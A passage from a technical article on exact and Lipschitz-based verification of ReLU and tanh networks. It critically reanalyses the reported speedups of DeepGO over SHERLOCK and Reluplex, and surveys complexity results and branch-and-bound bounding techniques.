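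DeepGO took only about eight times as long on the 6 × 250 network as on the 1 × 1,000 network, although the first has about 313,000 weights and the second only 3,000. Its running time therefore isn't proportional to the number of weights. The increase could come from a larger Lipschitz constant K or from each run of the network taking longer.

### Where the 36-fold speedup comes from

Ruan and colleagues report a 36-fold improvement over SHERLOCK, which is SHERLOCK's average time on the six ReLU networks (183 seconds) divided by DeepGO's (5.1 seconds). The two largest networks account for 97% of SHERLOCK's total time, so they almost entirely determine the result. On the other four, DeepGO was between 1.4 and 4.8 times as fast as SHERLOCK.

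The geometric mean of the ratios, which treats all six networks equally, is about 9, and the median is 3.7. None of these figures applies in general, because the factor depends on which networks a user has. A factor of 36 is misleading for networks of up to 500 neurons and much too low for the 1,000-neuron network.

The paper's other figure, a "nearly 100 fold" speedup over Reluplex, understates the gap because it excludes timeouts. Reluplex's average therefore covers only the two smallest networks, while DeepGO's covers all six. On the two networks that Reluplex solved, DeepGO was about 290 and 840 times as fast. If we count each timeout as one hour, the least time it could have taken, the ratio of averages over all six networks is about 500.

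Xu and colleagues calculated their speedups for DeepQuant in the same way, so their factor of 108 over SHERLOCK has the same weakness.

### The effect of inputs

With two inputs, DeepGO took 15.1 seconds on the 6 × 250 ReLU network and 14.8 seconds on the tanh network of the same shape. The activation function apparently made little difference to the running time, although this is only one pair of networks.

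Adding inputs one at a time multiplied DeepGO's time on the tanh networks by 4.0, then 6.7, then 6.8, an average factor of 5.7 per input. This fits DeepGO's nested search, in which each added input multiplies the time by roughly the number of evaluations per search.

On ReLU networks of up to 500 neurons, DeepGO's speed advantage over SHERLOCK was always less than a factor of 5.7. If one extra input also slowed DeepGO by a factor of 5.7 on these networks, and barely slowed SHERLOCK, then SHERLOCK would be faster. This is untested, because the comparison includes no ReLU network with more than two inputs.

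The next table continues the series beyond five inputs, once with the average factor and once with the last one.

| Inputs | Time at 5.7 per input | Time at 6.8 per input |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| 8 | 5.6 days | 10 days |
| 10 | half a year | 15 months |

These are rough estimates from only four measurements. They assume the growth factor per input stays constant, although it rose from 4.0 to 6.8 in the data. It could well keep rising, because a search with more levels needs a tighter tolerance at each level. The estimates also assume that K stays about the same, that every new input ranges from 0 to 10, and that the computer is the same notebook. A parallel version on a modern machine might be a thousand times as fast, which would cut the half-year to a few hours. If each added input multiplies the time by 5.7, four more inputs would cancel that speedup.

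In DeepGO's study of handwritten digits, Ruan and colleagues computed 560 ranges with eight free pixels each. This at first seems to contradict the estimate of 5.6 to 10 days per range for eight inputs, because at that rate the study would have taken 9 to 15 years.

The digit problems must have been much easier, and the width of the region and the tolerance explain much of the difference. Each pixel ranged from 0 to 1, with a tolerance of 0.05, while each input to the tanh networks ranged from 0 to 10, with a tolerance of 0.01. An evenly spaced grid needs K × width/(2 × tolerance) points per input, which is 500K for the tanh networks and 10K for the digits, or one fiftieth as many for the same K. DeepGO's adaptive search skips most of the grid and gains less than this factor of 50 per input, but with eight inputs, halving the number of evaluations per input makes the whole search 256 times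 as fast.

K probably differed as well. The digit networks output confidences between 0 and 1, which usually can't change very steeply when only eight of the 196 pixels vary. DeepGO also only estimated K for the digit networks, so some searches may have ended too early.

A limit like "DeepGO can handle five inputs" would not mean much without the width of the region, the tolerance and K. DeepGO can handle more inputs if the region is narrow or the function is flat, and may struggle with three if the region is wide and the function is steep.

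### Different computers, regions and networks

Ruan and colleagues measured only the DeepGO times in the comparison. They state that they took the Reluplex and SHERLOCK times from the preprint that introduced SHERLOCK.

| | Reluplex and SHERLOCK | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|
| Who measured | Dutta and colleagues, 2017 | Ruan and colleagues, 2018 |
| Computer | MacBook Pro, 3 cores, 8 GB of memory | notebook with an i7-7700HQ processor, 16 GB |
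| Range of each input | −1 to 1 | 0 to 10 |
| Tolerance | 0.01 for Reluplex, 0.001 for SHERLOCK | 0.01 |
| Networks | trained for the 2017 paper | trained again on the same functions |
| Networks per row | 1 | 1 |

The papers give different computers for the Reluplex and SHERLOCK times. Ruan and colleagues write that both tools ran on a 23-core workstation and that the notebook they used for DeepGO was "significantly less powerful". Xu and colleagues also report the workstation. But according to the preprint by Dutta and colleagues, the times came from a MacBook, and the workstation was used for a separate experiment with random networks.

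Later versions don't resolve the discrepancy. The journal version of the comparison, *Quantifying safety risks of deep neural networks* (Xu, Ruan and Huang, 2022), still lists the workstation. Dutta and colleagues did use a 24-core server in their 2018 paper for networks of the same one-layer sizes, but they reported different times. The copied times match the preprint to a tenth of a second, so nobody seems to have measured them again on another machine. The most likely explanation is a mix-up between the two experiments in the preprint, though we can't rule out a mistake in the preprint's own description. If the copied times came from the MacBook, DeepGO had no hardware disadvantage and may have had a small advantage.

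The tolerances also favour DeepGO, which was run at 0.01, while SHERLOCK was run at 0.001. SHERLOCK would probably have been faster at 0.01. DeepGO would have taken longer at 0.001 because a tighter tolerance requires more evaluations. In the |x − 0.3| example of the previous section, tightening the tolerance eightfold raised the number of evaluations from 7 to 11, which for two inputs makes the search about 2.5 times as long.

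It is harder to say which tool the input ranges favour. DeepGO's region is five times as wide in each direction, but the number of evaluations its search needs depends on K multiplied by the width, and the width alone doesn't tell us this product. For example, if we take a network with inputs between −1 and 1 and stretch its graph to five times the width, the inputs run from −5 to 5 and K falls to a fifth of what it was, so the search needs exactly as many evaluations as before.

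The networks are different. Ruan and colleagues trained new networks on the functions that Dutta and colleagues used, and two networks that have learned the same function can have quite different weights. So we also can't check whether the tools agree on the output ranges. Such a check would have shown whether DeepGO's K was large enough, at least on these six networks.

The 2018 paper by Dutta and colleagues gives an idea of how much such differences can matter. The table compares its times, in seconds, with the older ones for the five one-layer network sizes.

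| Neurons | SHERLOCK, 2017 | SHERLOCK, 2018 | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 17.8 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| 500 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 477.8 | 232 | 1.8 |

The 2018 times are for a newer version of SHERLOCK with a tolerance of 0.05, and they add up the processor time of all cores. They are as little as a fifth of the 2017 times. Compared with these newer times, DeepGO is slower on one of the 500-neuron networks and barely faster on the other. Its lead on the 1,000-neuron network shrinks from 265-fold to about 130-fold, which is still far too large for the set-up to explain. So DeepGO's advantage on the small networks is within the margin of error, but the one on the 1,000-neuron network is probably real.

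### A fairer comparison, without DeepGO

Dutta and colleagues also compared SHERLOCK with Reluplex on random networks, running both tools on the same computer with the same input region and 100 networks per setting. The previous sections gave SHERLOCK's results, and the table adds Reluplex's. The average times cover only the networks that each tool solved within 20 minutes.

| Inputs | Layers × neurons | Density | Solved by SHERLOCK | Solved by Reluplex | SHERLOCK (seconds) | Reluplex (seconds) |
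|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 66 | 0.47 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 × 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 53 | 4.6 | 207.5 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 0.05 | 100 | 3 | 0.01 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 0.5 | 64 | 12 | 40 | 621.6 |
| 10 | 2 × 10 | 0.5 | 99 | 86 | 1.65 | 42.1 |
| 10 | 5 × 10 | 0.5 | 91 | 7 | 16.5 | 433.2 |

The rows with 10 inputs isolate the effect of the number of neurons fairly well. Going from 20 to 50 neurons made both tools about ten times as slow on the networks they solved, and the number of networks Reluplex solved fell from 86 to 7.

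Adding inputs had a much smaller effect. For networks with two layers of 10 neurons, going from 2 to 10 inputs multiplied SHERLOCK's running time by 3.5 and Reluplex's by 17, or by about 1.2 and 1.4 per added input. At DeepGO's factor of 5.7 per input, eight more inputs would make the search take about a million times as long. The networks and regions differ, so the exact numbers don't matter much, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by differences in set-up.

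Reluplex's solved counts are less reliable. It solved more networks with 10 inputs than with 2, and it solved only 3 of the 100 sparse networks, which should have been the easiest because nearly all of them must have had a constant output. Dutta and colleagues report that many Reluplex runs stopped before the time limit because of an error in the solver, so a low count can be due to faults in the prototype rather than problems too large for the algorithm. In the 2018 paper, Dutta and colleagues asked Reluplex only to confirm ranges that SHERLOCK had already found. It confirmed 6 of 16 and stopped with an internal error on the other 10.

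Reluplex did better than SHERLOCK on some networks. Among the networks with 80 neurons and density 0.5, Reluplex solved 12, including 8 on which SHERLOCK failed.

In that same setting, SHERLOCK took between 0.03 and 1,023 seconds on the random networks it solved, even though they all had the same number of inputs, layers and neurons and the same expected share of non-zero weights. The ten-network comparison used only one network of each size, so SHERLOCK's times there could have been very different with other networks of the same sizes.

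### ACAS Xu

Ruan and colleagues also compare tools on ACAS Xu but give only orders of magnitude. Planet, MIP and BaB are other exact methods for ReLU networks. Planet combines a solver for true/false constraints with linear programming, MIP uses a mixed-integer encoding like SHERLOCK's, and BaB uses branch and bound.

| Tool | Order of magnitude of the running time (presumably seconds) |
|---|---|
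| Reluplex | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Planet | 1,000 |
| MIP | 1,000 |
| BaB | 100 |
| DeepGO | 100 |
| SHERLOCK | no experiment |

The DeepGO paper takes the other tools' times from a 2017 comparison by Bunel and colleagues, who used a desktop computer with more memory than the notebook that ran DeepGO. The paper presents DeepGO as similar to BaB and better than the rest. That may be right, but two times of the same order of magnitude can differ by a factor of nearly ten. It is also unclear whether the tools were timed on the same problem, since ACAS Xu has 45 networks and ten published properties.

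The range for Reluplex looks suspiciously like the totals that Katz and colleagues published for each property, which run from about 12,000 to 390,000 seconds. Several of those totals add up the times for around 40 networks. If the range does come from those totals, we can infer little from its upper end about the time for a single network.

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which suits DeepGO, but a time on the order of 100 seconds is still far below the 2,680 seconds for the tanh network, which also has five inputs. As with the digits, the number of inputs determines how fast the running time grows but not its starting value.

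The number of times a tool runs the network is easier to compare across computers than seconds. In the ACAS Xu test by Xu and colleagues, DeepGO ran the network about 13,000 times and DeepQuant about 2,000 times, so attempting a proof made the search about 6.5 times as long. That is a modest increase for five inputs, and it would grow with more inputs if each added input keeps multiplying DeepGO's runs but not DeepQuant's.

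If DeepGO had also run the five-input tanh network 13,000 times, each run would have taken 0.2 seconds, which is very slow for a network with 314,000 weights. DeepGO must therefore have either run this network many more times or spent most of its time on something other than the network's arithmetic.

### What a fair experiment would vary

A fair experiment would run all the tools on the same computer, with one processor core each, using the same trained networks, regions and tolerances, and would change one thing at a time.

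To isolate the effect of neurons, an experiment would use networks of different sizes trained on the same function, with at least ten per size. For depth, it would arrange the same number of neurons in one, two or more layers. For inputs, it would take one network with, say, five inputs and hold some of them constant, so that only the number of free inputs changes. The tanh series instead trains a new network for each number of inputs. The experiment would also test at least two region widths and two tolerances, because DeepGO's results depend so much on both.

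Four sizes, ten networks per size, five choices for the number of free inputs, two widths and two tolerances make 800 problems. With a limit of one hour per problem, each tool would need at most 800 hours, or less than two days on 20 cores.

The results should include how many problems each tool solved and a median time that counts timeouts as slow runs instead of leaving them out. It would also help to record what drives each method's running time, which is the number of unstable neurons and case splits for Reluplex and SHERLOCK, and K and the number of network runs for DeepGO.

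The networks should be ReLU networks wherever possible, so that the tools' results can be checked against each other. SHERLOCK finds actual inputs that produce very high and very low outputs. If one of these outputs lies outside the output range DeepGO computed by more than the tolerance, DeepGO's K was too small, and its time for that problem shouldn't count.

Much of the material for such an experiment is public. The 2018 paper by Dutta and colleagues links to SHERLOCK's code, and the code for Reluplex and DeepGO is also online. TrustAI's *DeepQuant* repository has a folder of ReLU and tanh networks for computing output ranges. Someone would have to convert the networks from Matlab into a format the other tools can read, and would probably want to add a current verifier to the three old ones.

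## Which parts of the cost are unavoidable in theory?

No exact verifier can run in polynomial time on every ReLU network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-completeness alone doesn't show whether neurons, layers or free inputs cause the growth, but more precise results do. If the numbers of layers and free inputs are fixed, the worst-case time grows polynomially with the number of neurons, although the exponent rises with the number of free inputs. For methods that only run the network, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and this can be proved without assuming that P ≠ NP.

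### From a logic puzzle to a network

Proofs that a problem is NP-hard usually start from a problem that is already known to be hard. Katz and colleagues started from 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a formula like this one true:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

Each bracket is a clause with three terms. This formula can be made true, for example by setting B and D to true and A and C to false. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign true or false to n variables, and every known method for deciding whether any of them makes the formula true takes exponential time in the worst case.

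The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. For a clause whose terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, a ReLU neuron helps to compute

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all three are false. The network adds up these values, so its output can equal the number of clauses exactly when the formula can be true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

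This only works if every input is 0 or 1. If all inputs are 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause counts as true, whatever the formula. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues computed

max(0, h − x) + max(0, x − 1 + h)

for each input, with a very small h, and required the result to lie between 0 and h. They intended this to force x to within h of 0 or 1. But Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it excludes nothing. At x = 2h, for example, the result is 0, which is allowed. It is also 0 at x = 0.5, so the published construction gives the answer "yes" even for formulas that can't be true.

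Sälzer and Lange replaced the expression with |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute it. They note that a 2021 journal version of the Reluplex paper repairs the construction differently.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that a "yes" answer is easy to check. Katz and colleagues proposed checking a suitable input by running the network, but they didn't show that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the neurons as evidence. Fixing this pattern leaves only a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Standard results on linear programs then guarantee a solution with short enough numbers, so the original argument works after all.

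The same reasoning shows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is fixed, however many inputs there are. With ten neurons, a verifier has to solve at most 1,024 linear programs.

### One hidden layer is enough

A network doesn't have to be deep to be hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange also built a network with a single hidden layer and one output. For n variables, the output is

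the sum of |xᵢ − ½| over all inputs, minus the sum of max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) over all clauses.

The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches this value only if every input is 0 or 1. Each clause that is false then subtracts 1. So the question "can the output reach n/2?" is the same as the 3-SAT problem. The example formula gives a network with 4 inputs and 11 hidden neurons:

| A, B, C, D | First sum | Subtracted for clauses | Output |
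|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Computing an output range within a small error, the task that SHERLOCK and DeepGO address, is also NP-hard. If the formula can't be true, the output never exceeds n/2 − 1. Rounding every coordinate of any input to 0 or 1 then leaves at least one clause false. If rounding moves that clause's three variables by s in total, the first sum is at least s below n/2 and the clause subtracts at least 1 − s, so the output is at least 1 below n/2. An output range with any tolerance below 1 would therefore show whether the formula can be true.

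Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is still NP-hard when every weight and bias is one of three numbers, such as −1, 0 and 1. So rounding a network's weights to a few values may speed up a verifier, but it doesn't remove the worst case.

### What the hardness result doesn't predict

The NP-hardness result covers all networks, including ones nobody would train, such as those that encode logic puzzles. It doesn't establish how common hard networks are in practice or at what size they become a problem. Katz and colleagues compare network verification to SAT and SMT solving, where solvers often perform reasonably well despite a poor worst case.

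The proofs also don't separate the effect of the number of neurons from that of the number of inputs. In the network with one hidden layer, a formula with n variables and m clauses gives n inputs and 2n + m neurons, so a longer formula usually increases both. We have to hold one constant to find out which matters.

### Few inputs allow few on/off patterns

With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line in the input plane. The lines divide the plane into linear regions, and each region corresponds to one on/off pattern. The first line makes two regions. A second line can cross the first once, which adds two more. The k-th line can cross k − 1 earlier lines, which cut it into k pieces, and each piece splits an existing region in two. N neurons therefore give at most

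1 + 1 + 2 + … + N = 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2

regions. Three neurons have eight conceivable on/off patterns, but with two inputs at most seven of them can occur.

For d inputs, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the maximum is

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N neurons.

| Neurons in one hidden layer | Free inputs | Linear regions, at most | On/off combinations |
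|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5,051 | about 10³⁰ |
| 100 | 5 | about 79 million | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 2 | 500,501 | about 10³⁰¹ |

This explains how a network with 1,000 neurons can be manageable. A verifier could solve a two-variable linear program in each of the 500,501 regions. At a millisecond per program, this would take a little over eight minutes. Doubling the number of neurons would multiply the number of regions by only about four.

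A verifier that splits on neurons also benefits, even if it never counts regions. When it fixes a combination of neuron states that no input can produce, a linear program detects the contradiction and the branch ends. Apart from degenerate cases, at most 500,501 branches avoid a contradiction, and each has at most 1,000 splits, so the search tree has at most about 500 million cases that some input can produce. That is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but still enough that Reluplex could time out on a network of this size with only two inputs.

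The saving disappears as the number of free inputs grows. When there are at least as many free inputs as neurons, the formula gives exactly 2ᴺ, and every on/off pattern may be possible.

### Depth changes the count

Each further hidden layer can divide the regions again. Inside one region of the first layer, the second layer's weighted sums are linear functions of the input, so its neurons can cut that region into as many pieces as they could cut the whole input space. The maximum numbers of pieces for each layer therefore multiply, and for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, the maximum number of regions grows roughly like n to the power of h × d.

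This limit depends heavily on how the neurons are arranged. With two free inputs, 1,500 neurons allow up to about 1.1 million regions in one layer and up to about 10²⁷ in six layers of 250. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, the limit is about 2 × 10³⁸, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations. Trained networks may have far fewer regions than these limits allow.

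But some deep networks really do have exponentially many regions, even with one input. Take the function

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)

for x between 0 and 1. It rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two linear pieces. If we feed its output into another copy of t, the result goes up and down twice and has four pieces. Twenty copies in a row use only 40 neurons but have more than a million pieces. In a single hidden layer, 40 neurons could make at most 41.

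### Can the exponent be independent of the number of inputs?

Counting regions leads directly to an algorithm. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe it as follows:

1. List the regions of the first hidden layer. For each region, store its inequalities and the linear function that the network computes there.
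2. Divide each region along the lines or planes where the neurons of the next layer switch, and repeat for every hidden layer.
3. Solve linear programs in each final region to check whether the output can violate the property.

For h hidden layers with at most n neurons each and d free inputs, this takes about n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the problem. For fixed h and d, the time is polynomial in the number of neurons, but the exponent may be too large for the algorithm to be useful. With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, n^(hd) is a million for two inputs and 10¹⁵ for five.

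A better algorithm might take, say, 2ᵈ × n³ steps. This is still exponential in d, but the exponent of n no longer depends on d. For 1,000 neurons and five inputs, it would take 32 billion steps instead of 10¹⁵. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of this kind. Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that ReLU verification has no such algorithm, even for networks with one hidden layer.

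The proof starts from a graph in which each node has one of k colours. The problem is to pick one node of each colour so that every two picked nodes are connected. With 100 nodes per colour, there are 100ᵏ possible choices. A single input can encode the choice among all 100 nodes of a colour, so the network built in the proof has only k inputs.

Suppose there are two red nodes with the numbers 1 and 2, two blue ones with 4 and 8, and two green ones with 13 and 21. The sum of any two of these numbers is different from the sum of any other two. The network has one input for each colour and adds up two kinds of narrow spikes, each with a height of 1:

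- For each node, three neurons produce a spike where the input for its colour equals the node's number.
- For each connected pair of nodes, three neurons produce a spike where the two inputs add up to the sum of their numbers.

If the red node 2 and the blue node 8 are connected, for example, there is a spike where the red and blue inputs add up to 10, and no other pair of red and blue nodes has this sum. If the nodes 2, 8 and 13 are all connected, the input (2, 8, 13) lies on three spikes of each kind, so the output is 6. If the graph has no such trio, the output never exceeds 5. A verifier can therefore solve the graph problem by checking whether the output can reach 6.

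The exponential time hypothesis is the conjecture that 3-SAT takes truly exponential time in the number of variables. If it holds, the exponent in the worst-case running time of ReLU verification must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, and listing all the regions is close to the best possible method in the worst case.

Some related questions are easier. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), by Froese and colleagues, deciding whether a ReLU layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs is fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension d. The running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial whose exponent doesn't depend on d. When d = 5, the first factor is 7,776.

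The assumption that the number of layers is fixed is also essential. Froese and colleagues proved that verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the network can have any number of layers. Their proof encodes many choices in one input number. With ten options per choice, for example, the input 472 stands for the choices 4, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer extracts the 4 by counting how many of the numbers 100, 200, …, 900 are no larger than the input. The next layer does the same for the tens, and so on. The remaining layers evaluate a logic formula on the extracted digits. So a verification problem with one free input can contain a search over exponentially many combinations.

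### Methods that only run the network

DeepGO uses only K and the network's outputs at the points it evaluates. Without assuming any conjecture, we can calculate how many evaluations any such method needs in the worst case.

Suppose each of n inputs ranges from 0 to 1 and the network returns 0 at every point evaluated. The output could still be negative between those points. If it changes by at most K per unit of distance, it could be as low as −Kr at a distance r from the nearest evaluated point. To guarantee that the minimum is at least −ε, every point must therefore be within ε/K of an evaluated one.

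If we measure distance by the largest change in any single input, each evaluation covers a cube with sides of length 2ε/K. Covering the whole region therefore takes at least

(K/2ε)ⁿ

evaluations. With ordinary straight-line distance, an evaluation covers only a ball inside this cube, so the number is at least as high. For K = 2 and ε = 0.05, the base is 20:

| Free inputs | Evaluations needed in the worst case | Time at 1 millisecond each |
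|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.02 seconds |
| 2 | 400 | 0.4 seconds |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 53 minutes |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 296 days |

Choosing the points adaptively can't reduce these numbers, because every evaluation returns 0, which doesn't show where a dip might be. Gradients don't help either, since they are also 0 at all the evaluated points. A method that reads the weights can sometimes do much better. For example, if all the weights in the last layer are 0, it can immediately determine that the output is constant.

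Many functions need far fewer evaluations than this worst case. If the output at a point is g above the minimum, no output within a distance of (g + ε)/K can be more than ε below the minimum. Evaluating a point with a higher output therefore covers more of the region.

For the earlier function |x − 0.3|, with K = 2 and ε = 0.05, an evaluation at 0.75 returns 0.45 and covers everything from 0.5 to 1. An evaluation at 0.3 covers only 0.025 on either side. Five evaluations, at 0, 0.206, 0.306, 0.417 and 0.75, are enough to prove that the output never falls below −0.05. DeepGO's search used seven because it had to find suitable points for a function that was not known in advance.

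A constant function needs all 20 evaluations with the same K and ε, because every output equals the minimum. A flat function needs fewer evaluations only if K is also small. With K = 0.1, the formula gives a single evaluation for any number of inputs, if we measure distance by the largest change in any one input. DeepGO estimates a smaller K when the output is flat, which may explain why it was quick on problems where the output probably changed little.

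Finding a small K that is guaranteed to be valid is itself hard. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no efficient method can replace the loose product of the layer norms with a close approximation for every network.

### DeepGO's complexity claim

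Ruan and colleagues claim a "lower computational complexity" for DeepGO, meaning that its task is NP-complete in the number of inputs that have to change, while the other tools' tasks are NP-complete in the number of hidden neurons. But NP-completeness is a property of a problem, not of the algorithm used to solve it, and it is measured against the length of the problem's whole description, including the network's weights. A claim about the effect of the number of inputs alone would have to describe how running time changes with that number when everything else is held constant.

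Their proof that the problem is NP-hard also starts from 3-SAT. Positive inputs stand for true and negative inputs for false. For each clause, the network adds up the absolute values of the inputs whose signs match the clause's terms. In the clause (A or B or not C), a positive A, a positive B and a negative C each contribute. The network then negates each sum, and w is the largest result. w is below 0 only if every clause has at least one term that matches the inputs.

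Ruan and colleagues state that the formula can be true if and only if w "cannot reach value 0". This is wrong, because w is always 0 when all the inputs are 0, so their condition would mean that no formula can be true. The correct condition is that the minimum of w is below 0. If some assignment makes the formula true, setting each input to 1 or −1 to match it makes w at most −1. Otherwise, w is 0 everywhere. With this correction, the proof works for inputs between −1 and 1 and any tolerance below 1.

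Sälzer and Lange criticize the same proof for a different reason. They object that the signs of the terms in a sum don't determine the sign of the sum, since 2 − 3 is negative but 2 − 1 is positive. This would be a problem if the network added positive and negative terms, but the sums for the clauses contain only ReLU outputs, which are never negative.

The proof that the problem belongs to NP has more serious gaps. Ruan and colleagues argue that searching over one input takes time linear in the width of the interval, because each evaluation replaces a dip with two that are at least ε/2 higher. But the number of evaluations can also grow in proportion to K/ε. Changing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 adds one digit to the description of the problem but can require ten times as many evaluations, and K can double with each added layer. The search time is therefore not polynomial in the length of the description,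 even for one input.

For several inputs, they propose guessing which inputs have to change and in what order, then applying the one-dimensional search to each. If this means a separate search for each input, it can miss the minimum. Consider

w = 2|x₁ − x₂| − x₁ − x₂

with both inputs between 0 and 1, starting at (0, 0), where w is 0. Increasing only x₁ or only x₂ raises w, so both searches stay at 0, whatever their order. The true minimum is −2, at (1, 1). If the proposal instead means DeepGO's nested search, it can find the minimum, but the number of evaluations multiplies with every input and is no longer polynomial.

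The version with a tolerance has a simpler proof. We can guess the input itself, rounded to a grid fine enough that rounding changes the output by at most ε, instead of guessing which inputs change. With K = 2 and ε = 0.05, each input has 20 possible values, so five bits can specify one value and 40 bits can specify a point with eight inputs. Checking the guess takes a single run of the network. This puts the problem in NP for ReLU networks. We can't infer much about DeepGO's running time from membership in NP, because a correct guess is quick to check but the search may have to consider 25.6 billion grid points.

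The claim is partly true, because extra neurons don't increase the worst-case number of evaluations if K, ε, the region and the number of free inputs stay the same. They only make each evaluation slower. The next table compares the three ways of counting. Its last column assumes that every input is between 0 and 1.

| Problem | On/off combinations | Linear regions, at most | Grid points for K = 2, ε = 0.05 |
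|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neurons in one layer, 2 free inputs | 10³⁰¹ | 500,501 | 400 |
| ACAS Xu network, 5 free inputs | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 2 × 10³⁸ | 3.2 million |
| Digit classifier with 350 neurons, 8 free pixels | 2 × 10¹⁰⁵ | 8 × 10³³ | 25.6 billion |

The figures in the last column are much better than the others only because K is 2. If 19 layers each had norm 2, K would be 524,288, and five inputs would need about 4 × 10³³ grid points. The other two columns can overstate the work because they count every case that might exist, while a verifier that uses the weights can often rule out most of those cases with a single bound.

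## What drives the cost of later exact verifiers for ReLU networks?

The verifiers that came after Reluplex and SHERLOCK still take exponential time in the worst case, but they settle many queries with few or no case splits. The number of splits depends less on the total number of neurons than on how many are unstable and how tightly the verifier can bound the output.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* notes that most modern verifiers combine case splitting with fast bounds. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier first calculates a bound on the output. If the bound is too loose to settle the query, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately, until every part is settled or one contains a counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that Reluplex fits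 the same scheme, with looser bounds than later tools.

### A neuron with a range from −1 to 3

Take a ReLU neuron whose weighted sum a lies between −1 and 3. Its output z = max(0, a) has a kink at a = 0, so linear constraints can't describe it exactly. The tightest set of linear constraints forms a triangle:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ a,  z ≤ 3(a + 1)/4.

The last constraint bounds z by the straight line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3). For a range from l to u, the constraint is z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l). The error is largest at a = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows up to 0.75. At the same point, SHERLOCK's encoding with M = 3 allows up to 1.5, and the constraint that Bunel and colleagues attribute to Reluplex, z ≤ u, allows up to 3.

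The triangle has two lower sides, so a verifier that uses it has to solve linear programs. It can avoid this by keeping only one lower line,

z ≥ αa, with α between 0 and 1.

The area between the upper and lower lines is 6 for α = 0 and 2 for α = 1, compared with 1.5 for the triangle. For this neuron alone, α = 1 is better, but the best α for the whole network depends on how later layers use z.

If 0 isn't strictly inside the range, there is no error. Splitting the neuron in the example produces two such ranges, from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 3.

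### From one neuron to the whole network

Linear bound propagation works backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. At each layer, it replaces each neuron with its upper or lower linear bound, depending on the sign of the neuron's weight. The result is a linear function, which is easy to maximise over a box by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. The verifier uses the same method on the hidden layers to find the range of each neuron.

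Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 3 and two hidden neurons,

p = max(0, x),  q = max(0, x − 1),  y = p − 2q.

The output y rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then falls. Suppose we want to prove that it never reaches 1.2. If we bound the neurons separately, p can be 3 while q is 0, so the bound is 3. With the lines, it is

y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4 − 2α(x − 1).

The right-hand side is at most 3 for α = 0 and at most 4 for α = 1. For α = 3/8, the terms with x cancel and the bound is 1.5. Changing the slope from 0 to 3/8 therefore halves the bound without any split. α-CROWN, one of the two methods that the verifier α,β-CROWN is named after, adjusts these slopes to tighten the bound.

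But 1.5 is still above 1.2, so the verifier has to split.

### Splitting neurons or splitting inputs

It can split on the state of neuron p or cut the input interval in half. Either is enough here:

| Part of the problem | Neuron p | Neuron q | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | unstable | unstable | 1.5 |
| Neuron split, p on (x ≥ 0) | on | unstable | 1 |
| Neuron split, p off (x ≤ 0) | off | off | 0 |
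| Input split, x from −1 to 1 | unstable | off | 1 |
| Input split, x from 1 to 3 | on | on | 1 |

The difference between splitting inputs and splitting neurons matters when there are more inputs. An input split leaves a smaller box of inputs, so the verifier can tighten the ranges in every layer, and one split can stabilize many neurons. A neuron split doesn't necessarily tighten the ranges in the layers before that neuron, and unlike an input split, it can create a case that no input satisfies.

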